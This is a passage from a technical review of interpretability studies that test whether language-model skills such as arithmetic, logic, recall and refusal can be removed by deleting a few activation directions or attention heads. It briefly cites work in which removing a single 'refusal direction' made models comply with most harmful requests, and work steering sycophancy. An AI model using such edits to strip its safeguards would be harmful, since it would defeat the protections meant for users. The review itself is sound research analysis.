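Merullo and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. The model kept 95 to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74 to 86% on questions about facts it had to recall, 66 to 74% on mathematics, and 3 to 16% on word-for-word recitation. The table gives some individual results, in per cent.

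| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |
| TriviaQA, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Object counting | 62.4 | 39.6 | 63 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
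| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |

One maths problem shows how specific the damage can be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and gave the total as 260. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps, but then wrote 20 + 80 + 160 = 220. Its reasoning was intact, and it could still do some arithmetic, since both multiplications were right.

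General damage doesn't explain the loss. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, an existing method that switches off individual weights to make a model forget chosen passages. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and BalancedSubnet's effect was slightly larger. Yet BalancedSubnet lowered accuracy on multistep arithmetic only from 29.2% to 27.2% and on GSM8K only to 61.0%. The drop in object counting is weaker evidence that their edit targets arithmetic, because BalancedSubnet also lowered object counting, to 45.6%.

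The evidence that logic survived is good for some tasks and weak for others, because the share of the original score that the model kept doesn't account for guessing. On formal fallacies, where the model judges whether an argument is valid, accuracy fell from 54% to 52%. The model kept 96% of its original score, but guessing would give 50%, so it had little ability to lose. The evidence is better for tasks the model could already do. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 82.8% on puzzles about who is telling the truth, and from 56.4% to 60.8% on ordering three objects from clues.

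The edit harmed recall more for less common kinds of facts. Accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the ranking by curvature, since a model is less likely to store rarely used kinds of facts in widely used directions. The model could still find answers in a supplied text, so the edit mostly harmed recall rather than the ability to understand the question.

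It is less clear why arithmetic should resemble recall. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many small calculations, or that precise calculation may need directions few other tasks use. They found that activations on simple sums were relatively strong along the low-curvature directions, which fits both explanations. They also note that these directions could contain a precise mechanism like the helix.

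The result shows that a skill can be partly separable from others without depending on only a few directions. Deleting millions of narrow components from each of six matrices left the model with about two thirds of its accuracy on school maths problems. In Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiments on logic, by contrast, deleting just one or two directions reduced accuracy to chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Merullo and colleagues chose their settings to suppress recitation, and an edit aimed at arithmetic might impair it more with fewer deletions. A small fraction of the deleted components could also have caused most of the loss in accuracy. Still, their edit gives some reason to doubt that arithmetic collapses when a few directions are removed.

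A model can represent numbers compactly and still spread the calculation over many weights. The helix describes the inputs and output of an addition, but the steps between them need multiplication and many neurons. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed most of GPT-J's feed-forward neurons at their average values, the model needed about 4,600 working neurons, 1% of the total, to solve 80% of the test sums. The set of 28 neurons in Llama is much smaller, partly because Feucht and colleagues edited only one layer and left the rest of the model working normally.

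## Can logical reasoning be reduced to one or two directions?

Judging a logical argument only requires a model to answer valid or invalid, whereas adding two numbers requires it to produce the right one of many possible answers. Kean and Boix-Adsera showed convincingly that deleting one or two directions reduces accuracy on logical arguments to chance. But those directions probably carry the model's answer, while much of the reasoning behind it happens earlier and in more places.

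### The minimal viable subspace method

Kean and other colleagues had previously reported a network in the human brain that specialises in formal reasoning and is separate from the language network. Kean and Boix-Adsera wanted to know whether language models contain anything similar, so they looked for a "minimal viable subspace", the smallest subspace at one layer that is enough for a task.

The search applies the sufficiency test at a chosen layer and rank k, keeping only k directions at every token position. Over 1,600 steps, an optimiser adjusts these directions so that the edited model's probabilities for the next token after the prompt match the original model's. The optimiser does not use the correct answers. The researchers repeat this for different ranks at 15 depths in each model and measure accuracy on new problems. Finally, they delete the k directions and keep everything else,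 without further training.

The optimiser measures how close the edited model is to the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and edited models give each token. If the original model is almost certain of the answer "1", and the edited model gives "1" and "2" a probability of one half each, the divergence is about ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or 0.69. A value near 0.69 therefore suggests that the edited model still answers "1" or "2" but picks between them at random.

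In both models, the rank needed falls sharply with depth, to one or two directions around the middle layers. Some of the higher ranks in early layers may reflect a failed search, so the reported ranks are upper limits. In Qwen3-8B, the optimiser got stuck at a divergence near 0.69 at layers 6 to 14 at every rank, apparently because a few coordinates are very large. One of them carries 99.98% of the variance from layer 6 onwards. Forcing the subspace to include two of these coordinates reduced the divergence at layer 6 from 0.67 to 0.0034.

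Trained subspaces can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied experiments that copy part of an activation from one prompt into another. In a small Qwen model, copying one trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. This is possible because the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1, one part can have an effect of 3 and the rest an effect of −2. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such parts, and most of the excess disappears when training instead rewards matching the effect that the network itself produces. Kean and Boix-Adsera's training is of this safer kind because it rewards matching the original output.

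Editing a subspace can also produce the expected output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The reverse test makes this less likely here, because if the model normally reached its answer by another pathway, that pathway would probably still work after the trained directions were deleted.

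### Ten thousand syllogisms

Each problem gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. The table shows the four forms of argument for the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink."

| Form | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
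| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

Kean and Boix-Adsera combined these forms with affirmative and negated rules, 14 ways of phrasing the rule, 48 sets of content, and two vocabularies, English and invented. They dropped 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, which left 10,720 problems, half of them valid. They trained the subspace on English problems in 11 of the phrasings.

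The next table gives average accuracy (%) for the two models on 256 test problems of each kind. The edits deleted or kept two directions at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and one direction at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B.

| Test problems | Intact | Subspace deleted | Only the subspace kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 99 | 51 | 99 |
| New phrasings | 97 | 50 | 96 |
| Invented words | 97 | 51 | 96 |

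Deleting the subspace hardly changed accuracy on exam questions, word recall, multiplication or a Stroop test, in which the model must name a word's ink colour, not the colour the word names. It also hardly changed the models' predictions of ordinary text. Keeping only the subspace reduced accuracy on these tasks to chance or below.

Some of the comparison tasks could not have revealed much damage. The multiplication problems use single-digit factors, because the intact Qwen gets only half of the two-digit ones right. On a pattern-completion test where guessing gives 50%, the intact Qwen scores 54%. The exam score averages 59 sets of questions, only three of which are about logic. If deletion had reduced scores on those three from 80% to 50%, the average would have fallen by 1.5 points. Separate scores for the three sets would be better evidence of whether the effect extends beyond syllogisms.

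The study reports no comparison with random directions, but deleting one or two random directions out of about 4,000 would almost certainly have no effect. High variance is also unlikely to explain the result, at least in Qwen, where the successful subspaces in later layers overlap with the very large coordinates no more than they would by chance.

### Inference or verdict?

Whether an argument in the first table is valid depends on which part of the rule the fact concerns and whether the fact affirms or denies that part. Neither property alone predicts validity. Suppose a model represents each property as 1 or −1 on its own axis. The valid forms are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the invalid forms are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the valid forms from the invalid ones. A linear probe can read validity only after the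 model has combined the two properties, for example by multiplying them.

In Qwen, probes classify arguments as valid or invalid almost perfectly by layer 21, and a straight line separates the two groups in the two-dimensional subspace at layer 22. The model had therefore already combined the properties, so the deletion removed the result but may have left the process that produced it intact.

The evidence is less clear in Gemma, where probes became nearly perfect only at layer 24, three layers after the deletion. In a two-dimensional subspace at layer 22, Gemma's activations cluster by form of argument. Because the edit keeps a component at every token position, one direction can also carry 80 numbers in an 80-token prompt, and later attention layers can combine them. Some of Gemma's inference may therefore happen after layer 21.

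Kean and Boix-Adsera's controls don't rule out the possibility that the subspace represents only the verdict on an argument. They changed the answer labels on the exam questions but not on the syllogisms. Deleting the subspace at layer 22 left exam answers in the "1" or "2" format intact, so the subspace there is not a general channel for those two digits. But a direction that represents "valid" rather than "1" would pass the same test. The tests with invented words show that the subspace does not depend on an argument's subject matter, but a representation of the verdict wouldn't depend on it either.

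Later layers give some evidence for the verdict reading. When the researchers kept only the two logic directions in Qwen, the model could also distinguish English sentences from nonsense (from layer 26 onwards) and recall words (from layer 30 onwards). These tasks have little in common with syllogisms except that they have two possible answers, so in those layers the directions almost certainly carry the choice of answer.

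The most informative control is PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction. The model reads statements such as "All cumps are plints" and judges whether a claim about a named individual is true. Deleting the logic subspace affected performance, but so did keeping only that subspace, so it evidently doesn't hold everything that deduction needs. Kean and Boix-Adsera say they will return to this result in their discussion but don't. The effect of deletion could come from disrupting either the inference or the final true-or-false verdict, because PrOntoQA requires both.

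In other models, the directions for "valid" and "true" verdicts do overlap. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms with plausible and implausible conclusions. They computed a validity direction by comparing arguments that a model called valid with those it called invalid. In late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, adding or subtracting this direction reversed nearly every verdict, while in early layers it had almost no effect. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, using statements that the model called true or false. In the two models they discuss in most detail, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, and adding or subtracting either one could change verdicts about the other property. Plausibility also affected Qwen2.5-32B's ordinary answers. It labelled every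 valid argument with a plausible conclusion as valid, but only 61% of valid arguments with an implausible one.

If Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace encodes a shared verdict of this kind, deleting it should harm true-or-false judgements more than choices between two exam answers. PrOntoQA is their only comparison task with true-or-false answers, which may explain why it was the exception.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, ran the kind of label test that the syllogism experiments lacked. They trained a linear readout to tell from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. They then negated the question ("Is the proposed answer incorrect?") or told the model to say "No" if the answer was correct. Halfway through the models' layers, the readout scored 0.78 to 0.79 in all three conditions, where 0.5 is no better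 than guessing. At 90% of the way through, it scored 0.81 for the original question but only 0.63 when the question was negated and 0.65 when "No" meant correct.

Jang and colleagues also found a few directions, typically eight, along which activations changed with the instructions. Ignoring these directions repaired most of the damage to the readout. For judgements of whether one statement follows from another, it raised the score on negated questions from 0.50 to 0.83. Models therefore seem to form a judgement by the middle layers and convert it into an answer later. Kean and Boix-Adsera made their deletions 61% of the way through Qwen and 44% of the way through Gemma, so their subspaces may carry the judgement that a conclusion follows, before the model turns it into a digit. Jang and colleagues studied different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

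Swapping the meanings of "1" and "2" in the syllogisms would test this directly. A second test could use problems that need the same inference but don't ask whether an argument is valid. For example, a researcher could give a model the rule about the desk, add that the desk is cool, and ask what colour it is. If the model still answered "pink" after the deletion, it could still make the inference and had lost only the ability to judge validity.

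### Where longer deductions happen

Studies of longer deductions have found mechanisms that involve more than one or two directions. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) had several models, including Qwen3-8B, write out deductions step by step. At each step, a model has to choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. For each of these decisions, about 3% of the attention heads accounted for most of the model's behavior. The heads that read facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and their contributions were more spread out.

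Disabling the identified heads sharply lowered accuracy on PrOntoQA and a similar test, ProofWriter, and lowered exam scores by less. Disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. With the identified heads disabled, the models still wrote deductions in the right format, but the reasoning was wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between identified and random heads in Qwen3 models, but in Mistral, disabling random heads was also very harmful. Many of the components used for logic may also serve other tasks, since most logic scores held up after the curvature edit that damaged arithmetic.

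In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) look for directions that a model's activations share when it handles the same reasoning in ordinary language and in symbols, and they use these directions to steer multi-step reasoning. Their subspace has a similar name to Kean and Boix-Adsera's, but it is a different object, and the two need not overlap.

### A direction for reasoning or recall

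Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used difference in means to find a direction that separates questions that require reasoning, such as school maths problems, from those that require recall, such as naming a capital city. They then added this direction when a model answered reasoning questions and subtracted it when the model answered recall questions.

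Accuracy rose in most cases and never fell. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, Llama-3-8B improved from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning questions and from 41.1% to 48.3% on the recall questions. Accuracy on school maths rose less, from 49.0% to 53.1% in Llama-3-8B and from 61.9% to 63.5% in Gemma-2-9B.

Adding the direction seems to switch a model towards reasoning rather than give it the ability to reason. Moving one way along the direction helped with reasoning, and moving the other way helped with recall. A fixed vector can't teach a model the steps of a maths problem, so the model must already have had the skill and used it too little. Hong and colleagues give a formula for deleting the direction, but their reported results come from adding and subtracting it, so they don't show whether a model can still reason without it.

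One of their results is weaker than it looks. They selected 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose activations were on the unexpected side of the boundary between reasoning and recall. Moving the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could only rise from 0%, and random guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would give about 10%.

The direction may also partly represent a question's surface features. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o score each exam question from 0 to 1 for how much reasoning it needed, and instructed it to add 0.5 if the question contained numbers. They point out that the direction separates the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats, which makes it less likely that the direction represents only surface features.

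*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested how much wording could explain the separation between maths problems and factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 of each, of similar length. A single direction separated them with 99.75% accuracy, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%. Nabi also tested a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The two groups were just as separable in that version, but along different directions, whose cosine similarity with the original ones averaged 0.45 across layers.

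In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with features chosen for being more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated 45 to 90% of these features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. None of the features they examined passed all their tests for tracking reasoning itself.

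The idea of a switch is still plausible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid that tests it. A base model without special training in reasoning writes the text, and a classifier taken from a reasoning model determines when to add directions that trigger particular kinds of reasoning step. If the hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the extra training mainly taught the model when to use skills it already had. Removing what that training added would then make the model reason less often, but anyone with the weights could restore the behavior by adding the directions at the right moments.

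## How common is it across skills?

Nobody yet knows what share of a model's skills depend on a few directions. We can't estimate it by counting the cases described so far, because researchers did not choose those skills at random. In the closest thing to a survey, which covers 24 skills in one small model, small edits to the weights weakened most of the skills but cleanly removed only a few.

### Why there is no rate yet

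Teams that want to show that a skill can be cleanly deleted usually start with one that looks likely to work, and teams that find nothing have less to publish. Suppose 100 teams each test a different skill and 10 succeed. If all 10 publish but only 5 of the other teams do, the published success rate will be 10 out of 15, when the true rate is 10 out of 100.

Choices within a study can have a similar effect. When researchers try many layers, ranks and token positions, some settings may look successful by chance. This is a risk in Steinberg and Gal's results on reading.

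Studies also count directions differently. The refusal edit removes one direction at every layer. The strongest selective edit against reading removes three directions in each of five layers, for a total of up to 15. Other studies count neurons, attention heads or components of weight matrices instead.

We also can't measure how common this is across skills without an agreed list of skills, which doesn't exist. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add numbers and to work out dates, so it is unclear whether those are one skill or two. Kang, Dabas and colleagues argue in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) that human lists of skills need not match how a model organises its behavior. They ran PCA on the activations of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for the same pool of maths solutions. In both models, one end of the top direction corresponded to symbolic calculus. The other end corresponded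 to conceptual reasoning about things like graphs in Llama, and to proofs about game strategies in Qwen. Choosing training data along such directions improved maths scores more than choosing it by human-defined skills, so the directions seem to capture something useful, though Kang and colleagues did not test what happens when they are deleted.

*No More, No Less* (2026) limits what a model can do by restricting the rank of its weight matrices. It finds no reason to believe that a single rank corresponds to a particular capability, and treats the question as empirical.

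### Low-rank edits for 24 skills

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove 24 skills from Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time. For each skill, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 200 to 400 short questions, then filtered out the bad ones by hand. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, such as "honey" and "milk" for "What do bees make?"

They edited the model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

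W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank of the correction and α sets its strength. The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a combination of r output directions. If W has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it contains 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-2 correction has only 2 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 16,384.

Projecting out a direction u is a special case of LoRA, because the edited matrix W − uuᵀW is W plus a rank-one correction BA, with B = −u and A = uᵀW. But LoRA can read any direction and write along any other, so it can add behavior as well as remove it. Developers normally use it to teach models new tasks.

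Fu and colleagues trained their adapters to reduce the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer. To protect other skills, they penalised any effect the adapter had on ordinary text. They also penalised large weights and rewarded sparsity.

They compared the method with eight others on five skills, using rank 2. One skill was identifying indirect objects, which means completing sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to". The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in that comparison and in a separate test of all 24 skills. The starting accuracies (%) come from the 24-skill test.

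| Skill | Accuracy before | Fall, five-skill comparison | Fall, 24-skill test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5 | 20 | 25.0 |
| Common sense | 94.9 | 21 | 38.5 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4 | 28 | 75.0 |
| Analogies | 79.5 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Indirect objects | Not given | 43 | Not included |

The edits in the five-skill comparison had small side effects. The model's average score across a broad set of tasks was 0.50 before the edits and between 0.47 and 0.50 after them, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

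### Were the skills gone?

The model gets a question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. If the five-skill comparison started from the accuracies in the table, the edits weakened but did not remove the four skills with known starting points, since the edited model kept 53% of its original margin over guessing on common sense and 32 to 38% on the other three.

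Results on the 24-skill test are more mixed. Six skills started below 50% accuracy, so there was little measurable ability for the edit to remove. Of the other 18, six ended between 40% and 60%, five ended below 40%, and seven stayed above 60%. Accuracy on spatial reasoning rose slightly.

Logical reasoning was the clearest success, falling from 93.9% to 51.5% while the average score across tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.46. Translation fell to 57.5% without lowering that average. Common sense also came close to chance, but the average score fell to 0.38. Three other skills ended near chance. Emotional understanding and following instructions had started at only 61% and 67%. Memory and context fell from 75% to 42%, but the edited model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

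Mathematical computation fell from 100% to 0%, but the capability probably wasn't completely removed. To score that far below chance, the model must still tell the two answers apart, unless the scoring counts ties as errors.

The training target may explain this. Fu and colleagues describe it as making the two answers equally likely, but under their formula, training minimizes the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's. This value keeps falling after the two are equal. It is 1.10 when the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, 0 when the two are equal, and −1.39 when the right answer has 0.1 and the wrong one 0.4. Fu and colleagues also report that some of their edits made the model prefer the wrong indirect object.

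The adapters could also have learned to recognise the test questions. The penalty on ordinary text favours an edit that only acts on inputs similar to the training questions. Such an edit might lower the score on "Translate 'cat' to French" but leave the model able to translate a paragraph. The test questions were new but had the same style as the training questions, so the experiment can't rule this out.

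The measurements are also imprecise, because each skill had only about 20 to 40 test questions. With 40 questions, each one is worth 2.5 points. On common sense, the same model lost 21, 36 or 38.5 points, depending on the experiment. Fu and colleagues also edited five larger models, which lost 10 to 38 points on common sense. For those models they report only the changes in score, so we can't tell how close any of them came to guessing.

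### How many directions is rank 2?

The "2" in these experiments is the rank of the correction to each matrix. Fu and colleagues applied LoRA to seven matrices in each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers, so editing all of them would involve 2 × 7 × 16 = 224 output directions. Only two of the seven matrices write to the residual stream, so up to 64 of these directions would be in that stream. In the five-skill comparison, they edited only the ten most important components for each skill, which would make 20 directions if each component is one matrix.

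Raising the rank did not consistently lower accuracy further. On common sense, accuracy fell by 21 points at rank 2 but by only 3 points at ranks 1, 4 and 8. On moral reasoning, it fell by 44 points at rank 1, which would bring it almost exactly to chance, and by 28 to 31 points at the higher ranks.

Fu and colleagues take this as support for the view that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces. But a rank-8 adapter can do everything a rank-2 adapter can, because training could leave the other six dimensions at zero. A worse result at rank 8 therefore shows that training found a worse solution. If α stayed at 16, the multiplier α/r would also have fallen from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8, making the correction weaker for the same A and B. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their rank-2 edits may not be the only or smallest ones that work.

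The comparison with other methods doesn't resolve the question either. Fu and colleagues added noise to the components those methods had identified as important. On the indirect-object task, this damaged the model's general ability to predict text much more than the adapters did. But only the adapters were trained to avoid such damage, so the result mainly shows that a trained edit is more selective than noise. A more useful control would be adapters of the same rank trained in the same way on an unrelated task.

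### Skills that depend on a few attention heads

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that depend on a few attention heads. They repeatedly disabled random sets of heads, measured the model's accuracy, and used regression to estimate each head's contribution. The method assumes that only a few heads matter for each skill and that the effects of disabling several heads roughly add up. It took 100 to 400 evaluations per skill in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5,120 when testing heads one by one and repeating the process to find each of the top five.

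They then disabled the top five heads for each of four skills in six Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 23 to 61 points, and scores fell by 7 to 49 points for writing code, 22 to 80 for swearing and 17 to 33 for rhyming. The average score on four general benchmarks fell by less than 4 points in every case.

In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the 1,024 heads accounted for 35 points of the fall in maths. Earlier research found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Disabling them may therefore stop the model from bringing the numbers together without damaging the neurons that add them. Bair and colleagues also found that models performed poorly when most heads other than those for the task were disabled, so the tasks also rely heavily on other parts of the model.

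The side effects are small partly because Bair and colleagues excluded heads that matter for many skills from their main results. Disabling one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths scores by 81 points and general scores by 38.

They describe localisation as a general organizational principle of transformers, but they also report a case where it largely failed. They looked for heads responsible for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method they tried greatly reduced accuracy on questions about these subjects. In two smaller Llama models, disabling a single head reduced accuracy to chance on both these questions and ordinary exam questions, while scores on other benchmarks held up. That head probably helped the models answer knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that they lost the hazardous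 knowledge.

Bair and colleagues also suggest that skills are more localised in larger models, but their results don't show a steady trend. In the Qwen models, disabling the maths heads lowered accuracy by 32 points at 3 billion parameters, 61 at 7 billion and 23 at 14 billion.

A skill may involve few heads but many directions, or the reverse. Each head in Llama-3.1-8B can write along up to 128 directions, so disabling five heads can remove information along as many as 640. Many heads can also write along the same direction. Arditi and colleagues examined the eight heads that contributed most to the single refusal direction in a small Qwen model.

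### Word pairs, parity and brackets

Two other studies suggest very different numbers of directions for a simple task. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) gave models five example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and asked them to complete a sixth. They roughly doubled the last token's components along three selected directions in five layers. In three older models, this changed 96 to 100% of the answers, while a change of the same size along the three directions least related to the task changed 1 to 25%.

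The results for the newer Gemma-3-27B were weaker. The change affected about 70% of its answers about people's sports and countries' capitals, but only 9% of its answers about products and companies, compared with 6% for the control. Lee and Vijayan did not delete the directions in this experiment, so the results show that the answers are sensitive to the directions but not that the model needs them. They also did not test whether the change harmed other skills.

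*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies parity (whether a count is odd or even) and bracket matching in two small models. Each run deleted directions until a linear probe fell to chance or the total reached 256. The parity runs in one of the models, a small Pythia, deleted 140 directions on average. All the bracket-matching runs reached the limit of 256, as did at least some of the parity runs in both models.

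The deletions reduced performance by 71 to 92% of its original value. Deleting 256 random directions reduced performance by only 1 to 2% for parity, but by 42% for bracket matching in Pythia. That model's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 256 removed a third of them.

Repeatedly deleting the directions a probe uses can remove far more than necessary, as it did with parts of speech in BERT, so these counts don't mean that the models need more than 100 directions to solve the tasks. But parity has only two possible answers, so the results suggest that some two-way decisions may not be easy to remove by deleting one or two directions.

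### The cases side by side

The table gives the main result for each skill. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy, and the control is the main condition the edit is compared with.

| Skill and study | Space edited | Number of directions | Effect | Side effects | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images, Steinberg and Gal | Residual stream, one or a few layers | 1 to 5 per layer | Falls of up to 75 points from one layer | Small in one model, severe in another | Painting over areas without text |
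| Refusal, Arditi and colleagues | Residual stream, all layers | 1 | Far fewer refusals in 13 models | Small, except on questions about popular falsehoods | Adding the direction to harmless requests |
| Language of a text, Punglia and colleagues | Residual stream, one layer | 10 | Retrained probe still 100% accurate | Not measured for full deletion | Random and high-variance directions |
| Addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark | Residual stream, one number at one layer | 9 | About as harmful as deleting the whole activation | Not measured | Deleting the whole activation |
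| Factual recall, Merullo and colleagues | Six weight matrices | Millions of components per matrix | Falls of 13 and 21 points on two tests | Arithmetic fell, most logic scores held up | Another method of forgetting |
| Syllogisms, Kean and Boix-Adsera | Residual stream, one layer | 1 or 2 | From 99% to 51% | Small on most tasks, but multi-step deduction affected | Other tasks and answer labels |
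| Five short-answer skills, Fu and colleagues | Weight matrices | 2 per edited matrix | Falls of 20 to 43 points | Average score fell by up to 3 points | Noise in components found by other methods |
| Maths, code, swearing and rhyming, Bair and colleagues | Attention heads | 5 heads | Falls of 7 to 80 points | Falls of under 4 points on general tests | Other ways of finding heads |
| Completing word pairs, Lee and Vijayan | Residual stream, five layers | 3, amplified | 9 to 100% of answers changed | Not measured | Three least relevant directions |
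| Parity and brackets, *Refit the Probe* | Activations, one layer | About 140 to 256 | 71 to 92% of performance lost | Not a test of other skills | Random directions |

The cleanest results are for refusal and syllogisms, where the model chooses between two outcomes. The effect on refusal depended on the system prompt. On a separate set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B complied 63% of the time without its default system prompt but only 4% of the time with it. When a model has to produce one of many possible answers, the edits generally used more directions, left more of the skill intact or had side effects that nobody measured. The main exception is reading in Qwen3-VL-4B, where edits using up to 15 directions removed most of the skill with little other damage.

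This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies differ in much more than the skill. They used different models and layers, and not all looked for the smallest possible edit. Merullo and colleagues, for example, targeted recitation, not factual recall. Only the language and parity studies compared their edits with edits to the same number of random directions, and only the language study also tested high-variance directions.

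Fu and colleagues used one method for many skills, but their results don't clearly support the pattern either. The model's performance on translation fell close to chance with little damage to other skills, even though translation has many possible answers. However, their questions only required the model to prefer one given answer over another, so every skill, including translation, was tested as a two-way choice.

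For a better estimate, researchers would need to fix a list of skills in advance, set the same limit on directions for all of them, and publish every result. The list would need to be fairly long, because if they chose 24 skills at random and cleanly removed six, the true share of cleanly removable skills could still plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%.

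## Why do some capabilities pass through few directions and others not?

The most likely explanation is that some skills pass through a narrow point in the model, where all later computation depends on a few components of the activation. Deleting those components can disable a skill even if it requires a lot of computation. The narrow point may be a switch that turns the skill on, a route that carries information from one part of the model to another, or a short verdict such as "valid". A skill without a narrow point, such as recalling facts about many subjects, should survive any small deletion.

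### A switch in front of a large computation

Suppose a model has worked out the product of two numbers and holds it as a vector c, spread over 100 components of the activation. One further component, g, is 1 when the user wants a calculation and 0 otherwise. A later layer computes

y = g × c

and the model writes its answer from y. Transformers can do something like this, because many of their feed-forward layers multiply one set of numbers by another.

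Deleting the direction that holds g sets g to 0, so y is zero for every problem and accuracy falls to chance. But all 100 components of c remain, and a probe could read the product from them. Deleting one of those 100 directions instead would remove only about 1% of y's squared length on average, so a comparison with other directions would make the switch look like the whole skill.

The result also depends on the value that replaces g. If researchers set g to its average on neutral text, and a fifth of that text involves calculation, y becomes 0.2c. That vector has the same direction as c, so the model might still answer correctly. Setting g to 1 would restore the skill completely.

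Replacing a deleted component with different constants could therefore show what it carries. If the component is a switch, one constant restores the skill on every problem. No constant can restore a verdict, because the model would give every argument the same answer, or a route for reading, because the route has to carry different information for each sign. Steinberg and Gal only set their components to zero, so it is unclear whether the directions carry the words themselves or partly signal that there is text to read.

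Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows that a single direction can depend on a large computation. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that intervening along one direction closed 54.5% of the gap between more and less sycophantic behavior on 300 new questions. Also intervening along a second direction while the model wrote its answer raised this to 74.9%. Reconstructing the component along the first direction with 85% faithfulness took a graph of 16,451 connections inside the model. A better search might find a smaller graph, but the computation behind this one direction is clearly large.

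### A store without a narrow point

Now suppose a model stores facts in a matrix. Each fact has a key k, a vector of length one that stands for a question such as "capital of Peru", and a value v, a vector of length one that stands for the answer. The matrix is the sum of all the pairs:

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

To look up fact j, the model multiplies W by that fact's key:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ + Σ (kᵢ·kⱼ)vᵢ, summed over all the other facts

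The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically with a dot product of about 1/64, so the interference is small. One matrix can therefore hold far more facts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. If we store 100,000 random keys and values and compare the output with each possible value, the right answer scores about 1. Most wrong answers score within 0.08 of zero, and the highest-scoring one reaches about 0.35.

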